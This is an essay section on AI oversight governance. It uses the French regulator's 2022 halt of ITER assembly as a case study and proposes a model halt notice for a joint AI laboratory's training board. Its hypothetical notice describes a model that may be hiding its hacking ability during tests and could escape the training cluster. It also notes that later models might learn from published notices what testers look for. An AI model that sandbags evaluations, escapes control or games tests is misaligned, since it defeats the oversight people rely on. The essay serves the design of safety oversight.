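ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in southern France. It has to satisfy the French nuclear regulator, ASN, so it is a rare example of a safety body stopping work on an international science project. ASN is more independent than a safety body inside a joint AI laboratory would be, since ITER does not pay or appoint ASN's members.

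In 2013 ASN set a "hold point" that required ITER to get ASN's approval before assembling the reactor inside the cryostat, the outer vacuum container. ITER applied in February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. A week before the deadline, ASN (2022) refused in a three-page letter signed by its president, Bernard Doroszczuk.

The letter gives seven reasons. Four concerned radiation:

- ITER now expected more neutrons than the limit it had used in the design.
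- Its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe.
- It had not finished designing the shielding.
- It was unsure how much radioactive material an accident could release.

Two of the reasons concerned the building, which would have to carry any extra shielding. ITER's structural model left out recent changes in weight and known defects, such as places where the base slab had come away from its earthquake bearings. It also left out some extreme loads. The last reason was that the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel ring that will contain the hot fuel, were misshapen, so ITER's planned welding might not work.

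To reapply, ITER had to settle its design and submit a new, self-contained file with all the missing demonstrations. ASN recommended that ITER first review the design thoroughly, with outside help. Meanwhile, it urged ITER to avoid doing anything to the misshapen sections that it could not easily undo. ASN gave no probability of harm, no estimate of what the delay would cost, and no date for looking at the case again.

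ITER expected the stop to be short. Writing for the organisation in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022) said that the refusal had not yet affected the schedule and that ITER aimed to give its main answers by that summer. Perrier explained that the step at issue was welding the first two sections together, which ITER considered irreversible. So in May 2022 ITER lowered the first section into the assembly pit without welding it.

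ITER soon had to take the section out again. Its *Machine assembly* reports that tests in November 2021, two months before the refusal, had found leaks in a thermal shield, one of the cooled panels that fit tightly around the vessel. The cooling pipes had cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep, and ITER decided to assume all the panels were affected. The misshapen edges also needed repair. The director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said the one consolation was that "it is happening at a moment we can fix it."

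All nine vessel sections were misshapen to some degree. ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair* estimates that the worst of the first three needed about 400 kilograms of added metal. Assembly restarted in September 2024, according to Barabaschi (2025) in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*. ITER has since lowered the sixth section into the pit, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* reports. But welding still needs approval from the regulator, ASNR (called ASN before a 2025 merger). ASNR wrote in its report for 2025 that ITER planned to apply in 2026.

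ASN's reason about the vessel was well founded. ITER confirmed the defect, found it in all nine sections and spent years repairing it. If the first two had been welded together, the edges and the cracked pipes would have been much harder to reach. It was partly luck that the halt kept the pipes accessible, because ASN's letter does not mention them. ITER also knew about both problems already and might have stopped without an order, although its decision to lower the first section suggests that it would have continued for a while. In its 2022 report, ASN complained that ITER had shown a lack of safety culture in handling such defects.

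The demand for a finished design looks less sound. Barabaschi later said it was neither reasonable nor possible to prove at this stage that ITER would be safe at the end of its life, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER director general promises 'realistic' project timeline*. ITER proposed to make its safety case in stages, using what it learned in each phase to support the next. ASN wrote in its 2024 report that this seemed appropriate for an exploratory project, but warned that ITER might get stuck if an early choice made a later stage impossible to justify. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the regulator exempted the vessel from pressure rules designed for ordinary reactors.

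The stop itself probably caused little delay. The planned start of ITER's main fusion experiments slipped from 2035 to 2039, but in *The ITER Project*, Barabaschi (2025) blames late deliveries, poor quality, the pandemic and unrealistic planning as well as "issues with regulator". The repairs would have held up assembly until 2024 even without the stop. On this evidence, ASN was right to stop the welding, even if it asked for more than ITER could supply as a condition of restarting.

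### A model halt notice

A one-page notice could include what ASN left out. The example below is for an imaginary run, three days after staff ordered a hold.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | The board halts run 14 from 3 March, by four votes to one. The chair signs for the majority. |
| **Scope** | No further training. Staff may test a stored copy on isolated computers. |
| **Hazard** | The model may be hiding its skill at breaking into computer systems, and could use it to escape from the training cluster. |
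| **Evidence for** | It solved 31% of hacking tasks in the standard test, but 58% after brief practice on similar tasks. |
| **Evidence against** | A smaller model showed the same gap, which staff traced to badly formatted answers. |
| **Probability of serious harm if the run continues** | 0.3% to 4%, with a central estimate of 1.5%. The dissenting member says 0.4%. |
| **Cost of delay per week** | About 2% of the run's expected benefit. Idle computers waste up to $48 million, or $12 million if three-quarters of them do other work. |
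| **What would change the decision** | An outside team will repeat the test with the formatting corrected. If the gap is under 5 points, the run restarts that day. If it is over 15, the board refuses the run until it receives a new safety case. Otherwise the board votes again. |
| **Next review** | 31 March. An extension needs a new notice. If the board misses the date, the run stays stopped and the chair must explain why to the member states within a day. |

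Anyone can check the decision with these figures. Suppose the outside test would catch four out of five dangerous models and never flag a safe one. At a risk of 1.5%, continuing loses 0.5 units on average, refusing gains nothing, and a four-week halt for the test gains about 0.6. The halt is the best choice at any risk between about 0.1% and 4.4%, so the board and its dissenting member should agree on it even though they disagree about the risk. If the model passes, the central estimate of the risk falls to about 0.3%, below the 1% threshold.

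The people who want the training run should not supply the numbers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a risk monitoring team, separate from the staff who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. That team could provide the probability range. An office that represents the public could estimate the benefits lost by halting. If the mandate told the board to ignore benefits, the board would include that estimate in its reasons without using it, and the separate decider would weigh it.

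Sometimes nobody will be able to give an honest range. The board should then say so in writing and name the information it lacks, as the FDA can when a company has sent too little to assess the risk.

### Boilerplate, secrecy and lost candour

A cautious board could soon start writing "the model's capabilities are uncertain and further evaluation is needed" on every notice. One test is whether the same words would fit a different run. The notice's line on what would change the decision is a better safeguard, because a vague board will find it hard to fill in and reviewers can later check whether the board did what it said. Neither would stop a determined board from inventing a specific concern.

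Secrecy is a more serious limit. A full account of how a model nearly escaped would help anyone who wanted to steal it, and later models might learn from published notices what the testers look for. The laboratory could give the full version to the decider, the research team and the reviewers, and publish a summary with the hazard, the cost and the review date. Without a summary, outsiders would know as little about the halt as they did about the restrictions on Fable and Mythos.

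Detailed reasons may also make the research team less open. In *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* (Physics Today, 2022), ITER's head of engineering, Alain Bécoulet, said that the regulator, ASN, had wanted broad safety margins, but ITER had instead supplied a detailed radiation model that kept changing. "We are trapped by giving too many details," he said, adding that ITER was considering telling ASN slightly less. A safety body inside the laboratory could avoid some of this by reading the test results directly instead of relying on what the team chose to submit.

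### Should approvals need reasons too?

If members must write a notice to halt a run but not to let it continue, they can save themselves work and argument by letting it continue. If writing and defending a notice bothers a member as much as losing half a unit of benefit, an impartial member's threshold for refusing a run rises from 1% to 1.5%. The threshold of a member who feels only a tenth of the benefit rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The duty therefore partly corrects a body that is too strict, but makes an impartial one too lenient. In a joint laboratory, it would usually add to the existing pressure to permit runs.

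The backfit rule is one-sided in this way, because it covers requirements that the NRC adds but not those it relaxes. The FDA's rules are more balanced. Reviewers who recommend a hold on a new drug's first trial must file their review within 30 days, and those who don't must file theirs within 60. A team leader who disagrees with a reviewer must explain why in writing, whether or not the reviewer recommended a hold. For many years the FDA's publication policy was even one-sided in the opposite direction, because the agency released its reviews of the drugs it approved but kept its refusal letters secret.

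An approval notice could use nearly the same form. The board would state the hazard that worried it most, its probability range, the benefit it expected, what would make it stop the run, and when it would look again. If both decisions take equal effort to write up, the half-unit on each side cancels and the threshold returns to 1%. The extra work should be modest, because the team's safety case already contains most of the evidence and the board would add its reason for believing it.

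The duty to give reasons would also have to cover implicit decisions, such as letting a run continue after a monitor raises an alarm. Someone should record who decided that and why. Waivers also need an expiry date, so that they don't pile up unreviewed as NASA's did.

Even if approvals and halts require the same paperwork, members would be blamed more for an approval that led to an accident than for a needless halt. After an accident, reporters would find the approval notice and print the signature beside the figure of 0.3%, while a needless halt would leave only a dull document about a model nobody had used. Members who foresaw this might start refusing runs again. The charter can reduce this danger by protecting members who followed the required method and by having reviewers publish the halts that proved needless alongside the approvals that went wrong.
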